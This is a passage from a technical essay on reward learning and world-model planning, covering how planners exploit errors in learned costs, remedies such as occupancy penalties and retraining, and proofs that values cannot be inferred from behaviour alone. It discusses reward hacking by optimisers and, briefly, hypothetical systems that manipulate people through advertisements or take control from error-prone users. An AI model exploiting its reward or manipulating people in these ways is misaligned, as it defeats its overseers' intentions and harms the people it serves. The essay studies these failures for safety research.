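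The robots in this study plan with a visual world model. The planner samples hundreds of action sequences, keeps those with the lowest cost, samples new ones around them and repeats. The cost is mainly the distance between the predicted final image and a goal image, measured in the features of a pretrained vision network. Although this cost is not a reward learned from an expert's behaviour, the experiments show what happens when a planner optimises a score that relies on a learned model's predictions.

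For most tasks, Jia and colleagues took the start and goal from a short section of a demonstration, so the demonstrator's actions were a known solution. For Wall, a simple navigation task, they wrote the known solution themselves. After each failure, they computed the planner's cost for the known solution. They counted a search failure if this cost was lower than that of every recorded candidate, and a scoring failure otherwise.

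| Environment | World model | Failures | Search | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a block) | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 | 5 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Wall (going through a door) | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| Metaworld (robot-arm tasks) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| RoboCasa (simulated kitchen) | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 | 10 |

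As a check, they carried out 900 of the planner's candidates for each of 64 other PushT tasks. The planner had failed on 20 of these tasks, and a perfect choice among the candidates would have solved only three of them. In the other 17, the known solution had a lower cost than all 900 candidates.

On Metaworld, the learned cost worked well on real images. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the images the robot actually reached, a random success had a lower cost than a random failure 94% of the time. When they applied it to the world model's predictions of those images, this fell to 54%, against 50% for guessing. In the failures, the predicted cost was typically 0.58 for the demonstrator's solution, whose real cost was zero, and 0.32 for the planner's choice. The world model overestimated the cost of the demonstrator's actions and underestimated the cost of the planner's, as one would expect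 if the planner was exploiting the model's errors.

Quadrupling the number of search samples had different effects on PushT and Metaworld. On PushT, successes out of 96 rose from 62 to 70 with DINO-WM, but only from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search found a plan with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but the real cost fell in only 48 tasks with one model and 53 with the other. Successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, though that rise could be due to chance.

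A larger search also covers different action sequences, so Jia and colleagues ran another analysis that varied only the number of candidates. They took 30 action sequences from demonstrations for each of 168 Metaworld tasks and chose from random subsets of them. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each choice would solve with DINO-WM.

| Candidates | Lowest predicted cost | Lowest real cost | At least one candidate succeeds |
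|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 54 | 68 | 77 |
| 30 | 50 | 80 | 95 |

A set of 30 candidates almost always included a successful plan, but the model's choice was barely better than a random one. Going from one candidate to 30 lowered success from 42% to 32% in the third of tasks where the model ranked the candidates worst, and raised it from 47% to 63% in the third where it ranked them best.

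The type of failure also depends on the model. When Jia and colleagues stored DINO-WM's numbers at a lower precision of 6 bits each, the share of scoring failures on PushT rose from 22% to 80%, though the tasks, planner and cost formula were unchanged. An engineer who has only seen search failures therefore cannot assume that more search will keep helping after the model changes.

### SAILOR

Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, describe a system that learns its reward from demonstrations as well as its world model. SAILOR starts with a diffusion policy cloned from the expert. When the robot is running, the system repeats four steps:

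1. The cloned policy proposes the next eight actions.
2. The planner samples 256 small corrections to this plan, and the world model predicts where each corrected plan would lead.
3. The reward model scores the predicted states, and a separate network, the critic, estimates the reward beyond the end of the plan. The planner shifts its search towards the better corrections and samples again.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the corrected plan, and the system plans again from the new observation.

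The reward model learns to give higher scores to the expert's states than to the system's own, much as a discriminator does. During training, the robot keeps practising, and the program retrains the world model, reward model and critic on the results. It also regularly trains the cloned policy to copy the planner's corrections, so that later searches start from a better plan.

Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door and using a tool to push a cube. On every task, it did better than a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. Giving the diffusion policy five to ten times as many demonstrations didn't close the gap on the tasks where they tried this, and its performance levelled off after about 100 demonstrations. SAILOR had the advantage of interacting with the environment during training, which the diffusion policy did not. However,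 SAILOR also did better than a method that had five times as much interaction and used reinforcement learning on a learned reward instead of a planner.

Jain and colleagues also report that SAILOR is robust to reward hacking. When they increased the number of sampled corrections, success improved up to the 256 samples used in training and did not fall with eight times as many. This is useful evidence against the simplest form of reward hacking, but the test is fairly mild. By Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula, going from 256 to 2,048 candidates raises the average largest error only from 2.8σ to 3.4σ. The planner also still searched for corrections to a sensible plan, with the same world model and reward. The test doesn't show what would happen if a different optimiser searched far from the cloned policy, or if a new policy were trained from scratch on the frozen reward.

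Several parts of the design probably make it robust. The search starts from the cloned policy's plan. Retraining the reward on the system's own behaviour lowers the scores of mistakes that the planner has found. The critic is a group of five networks, and the planner subtracts a penalty when their estimates disagree. Jain and colleagues' tests show that practising first with the cloned policy, training the world model on both kinds of data and copying the planner's corrections all improve performance, but they don't show which parts prevent reward hacking.

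### Intervening only when a policy struggles

Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, limit the search further by planning only when a learned score indicates that the robot is losing progress. The score estimates how close the existing policy is to completing the task if it carries on. They learned it from 200 attempts per task by that policy, each labelled as a success or a failure, so it too is not a reward inferred from an expert. The planner searches for a short correction near the policy's proposed actions, and then the policy takes over again.

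The score is a value function, so summing it over a long plan would cause the same double counting as summing Q-values. Crosby and colleagues do sum it, but only over a few predicted steps, and they need the sum only to choose a correction that the policy can continue from.

The method raised pi-0.5's success rate from 72.6% to 81.5% over 3,000 trials on ten simulated tasks, which were made harder by moving the robot and objects from their usual starting positions. The interventions rescued 369 trials that would have failed, but caused 102 to fail that would have succeeded. On a real robot that had to open a lunchbox, the success rate rose from 40% to 60%.

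The system intervened in 94% of the trials that would have failed and in 16% of those that would have succeeded. On one task, it did slightly more harm than good because the world model sometimes predicted that the robot had grasped a thin wine bottle when it had not. Crosby and colleagues acknowledge that their planner can still exploit such errors.

A score can detect failures well and still be a poor target for a planner. In a further experiment on four tasks, replacing the original score with another measure of progress reduced success from 80.9% to 67.8%. The new measure could still detect failures well, but interventions guided by it rescued 152 trials instead of 211 and spoiled 120 instead of 38.

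### Comparing the remedies

**Searching near familiar behaviour.** This is the remedy with the clearest theoretical support. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound for policies that act over many steps. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r on the base policy's behaviour, and measure each policy's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward in question. Then

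true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r,

where χ² is now the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. For example, suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy does only things that the base policy does 1% of the time. Then χ² is 99, and the bound guarantees a true improvement only if the proxy improves by more than six standard deviations.

Keeping each action close to the base policy's may not be enough, because small changes can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the occupancy measure prevents this more directly. The table shows the true reward in three simulations, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher (less negative) is better.

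| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The proxies in these three simulations were written by hand, but the bound applies equally to learned ones. The penalty would be harder to set in practice, because choosing the best strength in the simulations required the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty prevented a disaster, but the policy remained far from the best one, which may require behaviour that the base policy rarely shows.

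The extreme form of this remedy is to imitate the demonstrations without using the score at all. Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 demonstrated action sequences that best matched each task's start and goal, and had the robot carry out the average. This solved 127 of the 168 Metaworld tasks, while using a world model to choose among the same 30 sequences solved 84 or 87. But averaging solved only three of the 64 Wall tasks, because the demonstrators went through the door at different times. Starting the planner's search from demonstrations solved 59. Search did better than imitation where the model was accurate and the task needed precision, and worse where the model misjudged plans.

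**Penalising uncertainty** restricts the planner less in principle, because it can still choose unfamiliar plans whose scores are reliable, but it is hard to know which scores those are. SAILOR uses disagreement between critics, but networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. Watson and colleagues use a reward designed to be zero in unfamiliar states, which avoids estimating the uncertainty but treats all unfamiliar behaviour alike. Crosby and colleagues average five networks without penalising disagreement, and using only one lowered success by 8.3 percentage points. Averaging therefore helps with errors that differ between networks, but it can't remove those they share.

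**Retraining the score on the optimiser's outputs.** This deals with errors after the optimiser has found them. Of the three remedies, only this one supplies new information about unfamiliar behaviour, provided the new outputs come with real outcomes or fresh judgements. It also takes the most resources, since a robot has to make the mistakes before the program can learn from them.

A cheaper version reuses old judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method for language models that repeatedly retrains the reward model as the policy changes. It gives more weight to old examples that the current policy is more likely to produce than the original policy was, so a response that is now ten times as likely counts ten times as much. This significantly improved results on summarising and chatbot tasks. But it can't correct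 the scores of responses unlike any in the original data, because there is nothing to reweight.

When the only evidence is a fixed set of demonstrations, as in SAILOR, retraining the reward helps the planner while training continues, but the final reward may be of little use to a new agent. Discriminator training has the same drawback.

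## From demonstrated behaviour to human values

The retraining and transfer tests measure a system against the expert, so it can pass both and still repeat the expert's mistakes. That may be acceptable for a robot that only has to use a tool as well as its teacher does. It is a serious problem for *ambitious value learning*, which *Future directions for ambitious value learning* describes as using human behaviour to infer a utility function that is safe to maximise. A utility function scores whole histories, and a sum of rewards is one example. *Narrow value learning* aims only to find out what people want in a limited task, such as driving to work.

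### The argument against relying on behaviour alone

The case against ambitious value learning from demonstrations has three premises:

1. People's behaviour results from their values together with their beliefs and mistakes.
2. To do better than people, a system has to discard what comes from the mistakes and keep what comes from the values.
3. Behaviour alone does not show which parts come from where.

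If all three are true, demonstrations alone cannot supply values that are safe for a more capable system to optimise.

Suppose a driver can get to work in 40 minutes by motorway or 35 minutes by side streets, and takes the motorway on 88.1% of days. Suppose also that the driver follows the maximum-entropy model, with rewards measured in minutes and a temperature of 2.5 minutes. The driver may know both times but like motorways enough to give up 10 minutes for one, or may care only about time and always underestimate the motorway by 10 minutes. In both cases the motorway seems 5 minutes better, which gives the observed 88.1%. The two explanations also give the same probabilities for every other choice between a motorway and side streets. But a system that optimises the driver's reward will always take the motorway if it assumes the first explanation, and the side streets if it assumes the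 second.

Few people would dispute that behaviour reflects mistakes as well as values. It is less clear that a system needs to do better than people, since it could match them instead. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* argues that economic incentives will push developers to build systems that exceed human performance, probably with unsafe techniques if no safe ones are available.

### Planners and rewards

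Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a strong version of the third premise. They define a *planner* p as whatever turns a person's reward R into a policy, so it includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the analyst already knows π for every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

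Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. This holds because, for any reward R and policy π, there is a planner p that ignores its input and always returns π, so p(R) = π.

Suppose an expert in the two-door hall always goes to room B, before and after somebody swaps the doors. At least four explanations fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What a capable system would do with this reward |
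|---|---|---|
| Rational: maximises the return | 2 for leaving room B | Go to room B |
| Anti-rational: minimises the return | −2 for leaving room B | Avoid room B |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Greedy: maximises the reward of the next step | 1 for whatever the expert does | Copy the expert |

The greedy planner's reward measures how closely behaviour matches the expert's, but it is presented as the expert's values. When the analyst knows how the expert plans, watching the expert in a second environment can rule out some candidate rewards. A second environment doesn't help here, because all four explanations predict the same behaviour in both halls, and explanations that agree in this way can be constructed for any set of environments.

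Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy a system adopts, that policy has at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function the system cannot rule out.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories of gravity make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. The choice between explanations of preferences does matter, because a system acts on the preferences it infers. The rational and anti-rational explanations predict the same behaviour from the expert, but a system that maximises the reward from one will do the opposite of a system that maximises the reward from the other.

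### Why simple explanations are not enough

Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any compatible pair can produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
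2. The indifferent and greedy explanations need only the policy and a few extra lines of code. They are therefore among the simplest explanations available.
3. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to contain more information, such as the strength of each bias.

Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a person's judgement, illustrates the last step. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such details. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, so the policy alone isn't enough to determine the details.

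The first two steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. Even if the conjecture is wrong, a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a reasonable explanation from its negative. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise takes only a few more symbols, and the resulting pair predicts the same behaviour.

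Limiting only the complexity of the reward doesn't help either, because a reward of zero is as simple as possible. Limits on the planner's complexity alone still allow the greedy explanation, because its planner is trivial. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the problem remains even if the complexity measure includes a program's running time.

### Unlimited data about one person

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without relying on absurd explanations. In his "easy goal inference problem", the analyst has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

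Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but accuracy is the wrong standard here, because even a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to mimic that person. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

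He doubts that describing how people depart from rationality is any easier than describing their behaviour completely. A principled search for what the human brain optimises might well arrive at reproductive success, which isn't the answer anyone wants. Advances in cognitive science could help, but he thinks they are more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

This argument leaves more room for a solution than the theorem does. Christiano asks only for a reasonable approximation, and he thinks simple error models have worked well enough in narrow domains. He doubts whether anyone can extend them to decisions with wide consequences, such as how to design a city or run a company.

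### Assuming part of the human model

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring values. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond observation and a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number of them would be enough to infer the rest from data.

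The most direct approach is to write down a known bias and correct for it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through the night and still misses the deadline. A system designed to account for people underestimating how long tasks take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time.

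A known bias can make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a choice between two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an analyst who knows about the optimism can learn more from them than from the rational person.

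But the correction depends on assuming the right bias. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards would infer that the student enjoys the long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that then deletes the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

The analyst could also look inside the planner. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob and calls. She may want to win money and believe her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe from his confident play that his are better. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when her chances were good or bad.

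This depends on knowing what the variables in the code stand for, and finding the corresponding quantities in a human brain is much harder. In practice, we could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that we would already need many normative assumptions to interpret her play.

### Learning biases across tasks

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a demonstrator's biases instead of having them built in. Their program represents the demonstrator's planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. They assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and tried two further assumptions to avoid the impossibility result.

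In one version, the experimenter knows the demonstrator's reward for some tasks. The program trains the network to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour on those tasks, then freezes the network. On each new task, it adjusts the reward until the network's output matches what the demonstrator did. In the other version, the experimenter knows none of the rewards, so the program assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal and pushes the network towards optimal planning. Without one of these assumptions, the program could conclude that a perfect demonstrator was minimising the negative of the true reward.

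The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around small grids. Some gave too much weight to immediate rewards, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the demonstrators' planner sometimes recovered a better reward than assuming the wrong bias. But this benefit was small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network, even when the experimenters supplied some of the rewards.

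The loss is partly an engineering problem, and Shah and colleagues expect the approach to improve as neural planners do. But a better network would not make the first assumption true. They call that assumption strong because people may use different rules of thumb in different tasks. For example, a driver who misjudges motorways may be excellent at judging how long a meeting will take. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases.

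### Inferring beliefs along with preferences

Economists have long tried to recover beliefs as well as preferences. Rawat and Rust say structural econometrics aims to infer a person's reward, discount factor and beliefs about the dynamics from their choices. Choices alone cannot determine all of these. In the hall example, the same choices fit both a correct map with the reward in room B and a reversed map with the reward in room C.

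A common way to fill the gap is to assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match how the world behaves. This is reasonable for a professional who makes the same decision every day and sees the results. But the assumption rules out a lasting error about travel times, so it would force us to conclude that the commuter likes motorways.

A stronger approach is to measure the commuter's beliefs separately, or change them. Suppose a navigation system shows the commuter the correct times, and the commuter believes it. A driver who likes motorways will still take the motorway 88.1% of the time, while a driver who only cares about time will now take it 11.9% of the time. The experiment therefore distinguishes two explanations that fit the original choices equally well.

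The experiment depends on knowing that the driver believed the display. A driver who keeps to the motorway might prefer that road or might distrust the navigation system. The analyst could ask the driver, but would then have to decide how far to trust the answer. This problem is much milder than the original one, because we have good reason to think people can usually report how long they expect a journey to take. They may be less reliable in reporting what they ultimately value.

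### Questions, comparisons and uncertainty

Asking people to answer questions or compare outcomes gives an analyst evidence that ordinary behaviour may not provide. The formal problem remains, because answers are also behaviour, and Christiano's table of everything a person would do already includes their answers to every possible question. But the analyst can now add a plausible assumption, for example that people make fewer mistakes when they reflect calmly than when they act in a hurry.

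*Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests building in such assumptions explicitly. A system might treat regret as evidence of a mistake, or assume that people's words and actions mostly agree and use rules to resolve conflicts between them. Another proposal is to ask people how they would like to live while they work out their values, and then learn only from lives of that kind. These ideas seem more promising than learning from actions alone, but the assumptions can still be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people judge their own values.

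The problem gets worse if the system can influence the people it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. More generally, a system can score well by steering people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Even a system with an otherwise right reward might do best by taking control away from someone who often makes mistakes. To prevent this, the reward would have to include the value people place on making their own decisions.

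Keeping several candidate rewards does not remove the difficulty either. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* points out that once a system has learned all it can, it will maximise the average of the remaining candidates, which is again a single function. If the two explanations of the commuter's behaviour start out equally likely, no recorded trip will change that. The average reward then includes a preference for motorways worth 5 minutes, which neither explanation supports. Uncertainty is useful while the system can still ask a question that would distinguish between the candidates.

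### How errors in the human model affect the reward

All these replies need a model of the person, and every such model will be wrong to some extent. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors the standard models can tolerate.

If the analyst assumes that people always act optimally, any mistake a person makes can lead the analyst to infer a reward with the wrong best policies. The *Boltzmann-rational* model is more robust to mistakes. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return from taking that action and acting perfectly afterwards, and β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. An analyst who uses this model will recover a reward with the right best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if the exact probabilities are quite different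 from those in the model.

The commuter who misjudges motorways does not meet even this lenient condition, because they usually take the slower route. The model can accommodate many patterns of random error, but not a bias that makes a worse action the most common choice.

A stricter requirement is that the reward rank all policies correctly, not only identify the best ones. Under this requirement, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to a wrong β but to no other misspecification. The maximum-entropy model is similarly robust to a wrong temperature, which only rescales the reward.

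None of these models guarantees the right optimal policies if the analyst has the wrong discount factor or dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even a nearly correct value does not guarantee a similar reward, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would give one.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as those from reward shaping, and puts both rewards on a common scale. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong by any amount, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance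 below 0.5.

Suppose a driver can go home directly or stop at a shop on the way. Add 990 to the reward for driving to the shop and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second change is worth −990 at the start of the trip, so the two cancel and the driver's behaviour stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.98, the second change is worth only −980, so going to the shop gains 10. Reversing both signs makes going to the shop lose 10. An analyst who assumes 0.99 cannot choose between these rewards, although they favour opposite decisions for someone whose discount factor is 0.98.

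The retraining test would not reveal the error. If the analyst uses the recovered reward to train a new policy in the same environment with the same wrong discount factor, the policy reproduces the observed behaviour exactly.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the effect of wrong dynamics with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right goes right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. The numbers below are an example of how two rewards can be identical on this grid.

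| Actual move | One reward | Another reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, and trying to go left earns −1. If the grid stops being slippery, going right earns more under one reward and going left earns more under the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result about wrong dynamics to any policy that depends on the reward only through the optimal Q-function.

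Small errors in the measured policy can also reverse the inferred preference. In the hall, an expert who picks door b 51% of the time slightly prefers room B, and one who picks it 49% of the time slightly prefers room C, so an error of two percentage points reverses the ranking of the rooms. Under Skalse and Abate's measure, this is the largest possible error, although the wrong room gives the expert only 0.04 less reward. This result is therefore less alarming than the ones about discounting and dynamics, where the size of the mistake has no limit.

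All of these are worst cases, so they don't show that IRL usually fails. The shop example needs artificial payments of about 1,000 that nearly cancel, and an algorithm that favours small rewards would avoid them. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards might remove many of the bad cases, as long as the true reward is still allowed. The theorems do show that a nearly correct human model doesn't by itself justify confidence in the reward, so an engineer also needs reasons to trust the restrictions.

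### Fitting the data and fitting the task

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, respond to this problem by no longer requiring the reward to fit the demonstrations as closely as possible. They distinguish *data alignment*, or fitting the demonstrations, from *task alignment*. A task divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a reward is task-aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one. *PAGAR* (2023), an earlier paper on the same method, expresses task alignment in terms of success, so that a high enough score guarantees that the policy accomplishes the task and a low score means that it fails.

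In the case of the taxi firm whose drivers speed, a reward for speeding would fit the data but not the task.

Zhou and Li's method, Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR), keeps a set of candidate rewards. It includes every reward under which the expert does nearly as well as the best possible policy, with an adjustable margin. Training then repeats two steps:

1. The program searches the set for the reward under which the current policy has the largest regret. To estimate the regret, it trains a rival policy, the antagonist, to do as well as possible under that reward.
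2. The program improves the current policy, the protagonist, to reduce this regret.

A policy trained with PAGAR should do reasonably well under all the candidate rewards. Zhou and Li prove that a policy is acceptable if the candidates include a task-aligned reward and few enough policies do as well as it does under every candidate. They report that PAGAR did better than standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and when the environment changed.

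In the commuter example, the driver falls short of the best policy by an average of 0.6 minutes under the reward that includes a liking for motorways, and by 4.4 minutes under the reward for time alone. With a margin of 1 minute, only the first reward remains a candidate, and the system always takes the motorway. With a margin of 5 minutes, both rewards are candidates. If they are the only two, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret takes each route half the time, and its regret is 2.5 minutes under either reward.

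PAGAR therefore limits the damage from a wrong explanation without identifying which explanation is right. A wider margin allows for larger mistakes by the expert, but it also admits more rewards that nobody intended. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a narrow margin and adjusting it based on how well the learned policy works. Somebody then has to judge whether the policy is acceptable, and that judgement adds information about the task that the demonstrations lacked.

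### Keeping to narrow tasks

Much of the argument does not apply to narrow value learning, which is limited to tasks in which people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is good enough. Christiano thinks this can work for driving from one place to another. The Google Maps system is a good example. Its developers fitted a route preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Even if the model mistakes some habits for preferences, a user can ignore a bad route, and the company can measure whether people follow the suggested routes.

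Some economic questions are also narrow enough for this approach. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car buyers' preferences. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so there was little data on how buyers would respond to a lower tax. The estimated model predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would raise more revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off.

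These predictions depend on the human model in different ways. A government could check the forecasts of revenue and emissions after changing the taxes, but the claim that people would be better off also assumes that their purchases reflect what is good for them. If buyers systematically underestimate fuel costs, the model might predict their purchases correctly and still give a wrong estimate of their welfare.

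Using IRL for narrow tasks is therefore practical, but it doesn't solve the ambitious problem. Combining many narrow rewards into a plan for a city would require deciding how to trade them off, and the plan would create situations that none of the original tasks covered. Christiano accepts that narrow IRL could be a building block for a wider solution, but thinks new ideas would be necessary.

### Imitating people or optimising for them

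Imitation objectives and IRL rewards fail differently when the demonstrations contain mistakes. Suppose that the commuter cares only about time but underestimates every motorway journey by 10 minutes. The table gives average travel times for the commute and for a new trip that takes 44 minutes by motorway or 35 by side streets, assuming that an imitator has learned the commuter's choices accurately for both.

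| System | Commute | New trip |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | 39.4 minutes | 40.4 minutes |
| Imitation objective, sampled | 39.4 minutes | 40.4 minutes |
| IRL reward, assuming the driver knows the times | 40 minutes | 44 minutes |
| IRL reward, correcting for the driver's error | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |

The sampled imitator repeats the driver's error but doesn't make it worse. Optimising the IRL reward gives the best result if the model of the human is right, but the worst if it is wrong, because the system then consistently optimises a mistaken reward.

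A more thorough search can magnify the mistake further. Suppose no recorded trip used more than one stretch of motorway. Then we can't tell from the recordings whether the supposed liking is worth 10 minutes per trip or 10 minutes per stretch. If the algorithm assigns it to each stretch, a planner that finds a route with four stretches will choose it even if it takes up to 40 minutes longer. An accurate imitator would hardly ever take such a route, since the driver didn't.

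Correcting for a bias that doesn't exist is also harmful. If the commuter really likes motorways but the analyst attributes that choice to a 10-minute error, the system will always use side streets, and the commuter will lose the equivalent of 5 minutes on every trip. The choice between imitation and IRL therefore depends on how much the analyst knows about the person's mistakes, and how bad the outcome would be if the analyst were wrong about them.

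A powerful planner does not remove the need for this knowledge, as a dispute about one AI design shows. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposed an agent that uses a world model to find plans with a low cost. The designers write one part of the cost by hand, and a trainable critic learns to predict that part's future values. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in a 2023 essay that this leaves a technical alignment problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to write a cost that would reliably make such an agent behave well. Learning the cost from human behaviour would avoid writing it by hand, but the designers would then need a model of human mistakes.

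Some methods use both kinds of learned function. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* mentions *quantilizers*, which rank the actions in some distribution by expected utility and pick at random from the top few per cent. The distribution could come from an imitator and the ranking from an IRL reward. On the commute, a quantilizer that picks from the top half of the driver's choices would average 40 minutes with the wrong reward and 38.8 with the right one, compared with the driver's 39.4. It can at most double the probability of anything the driver does, so it never takes a route that the driver never takes. However, even with the right reward, it saves only 0.6 of the 4.4 minutes that full optimisation would save.
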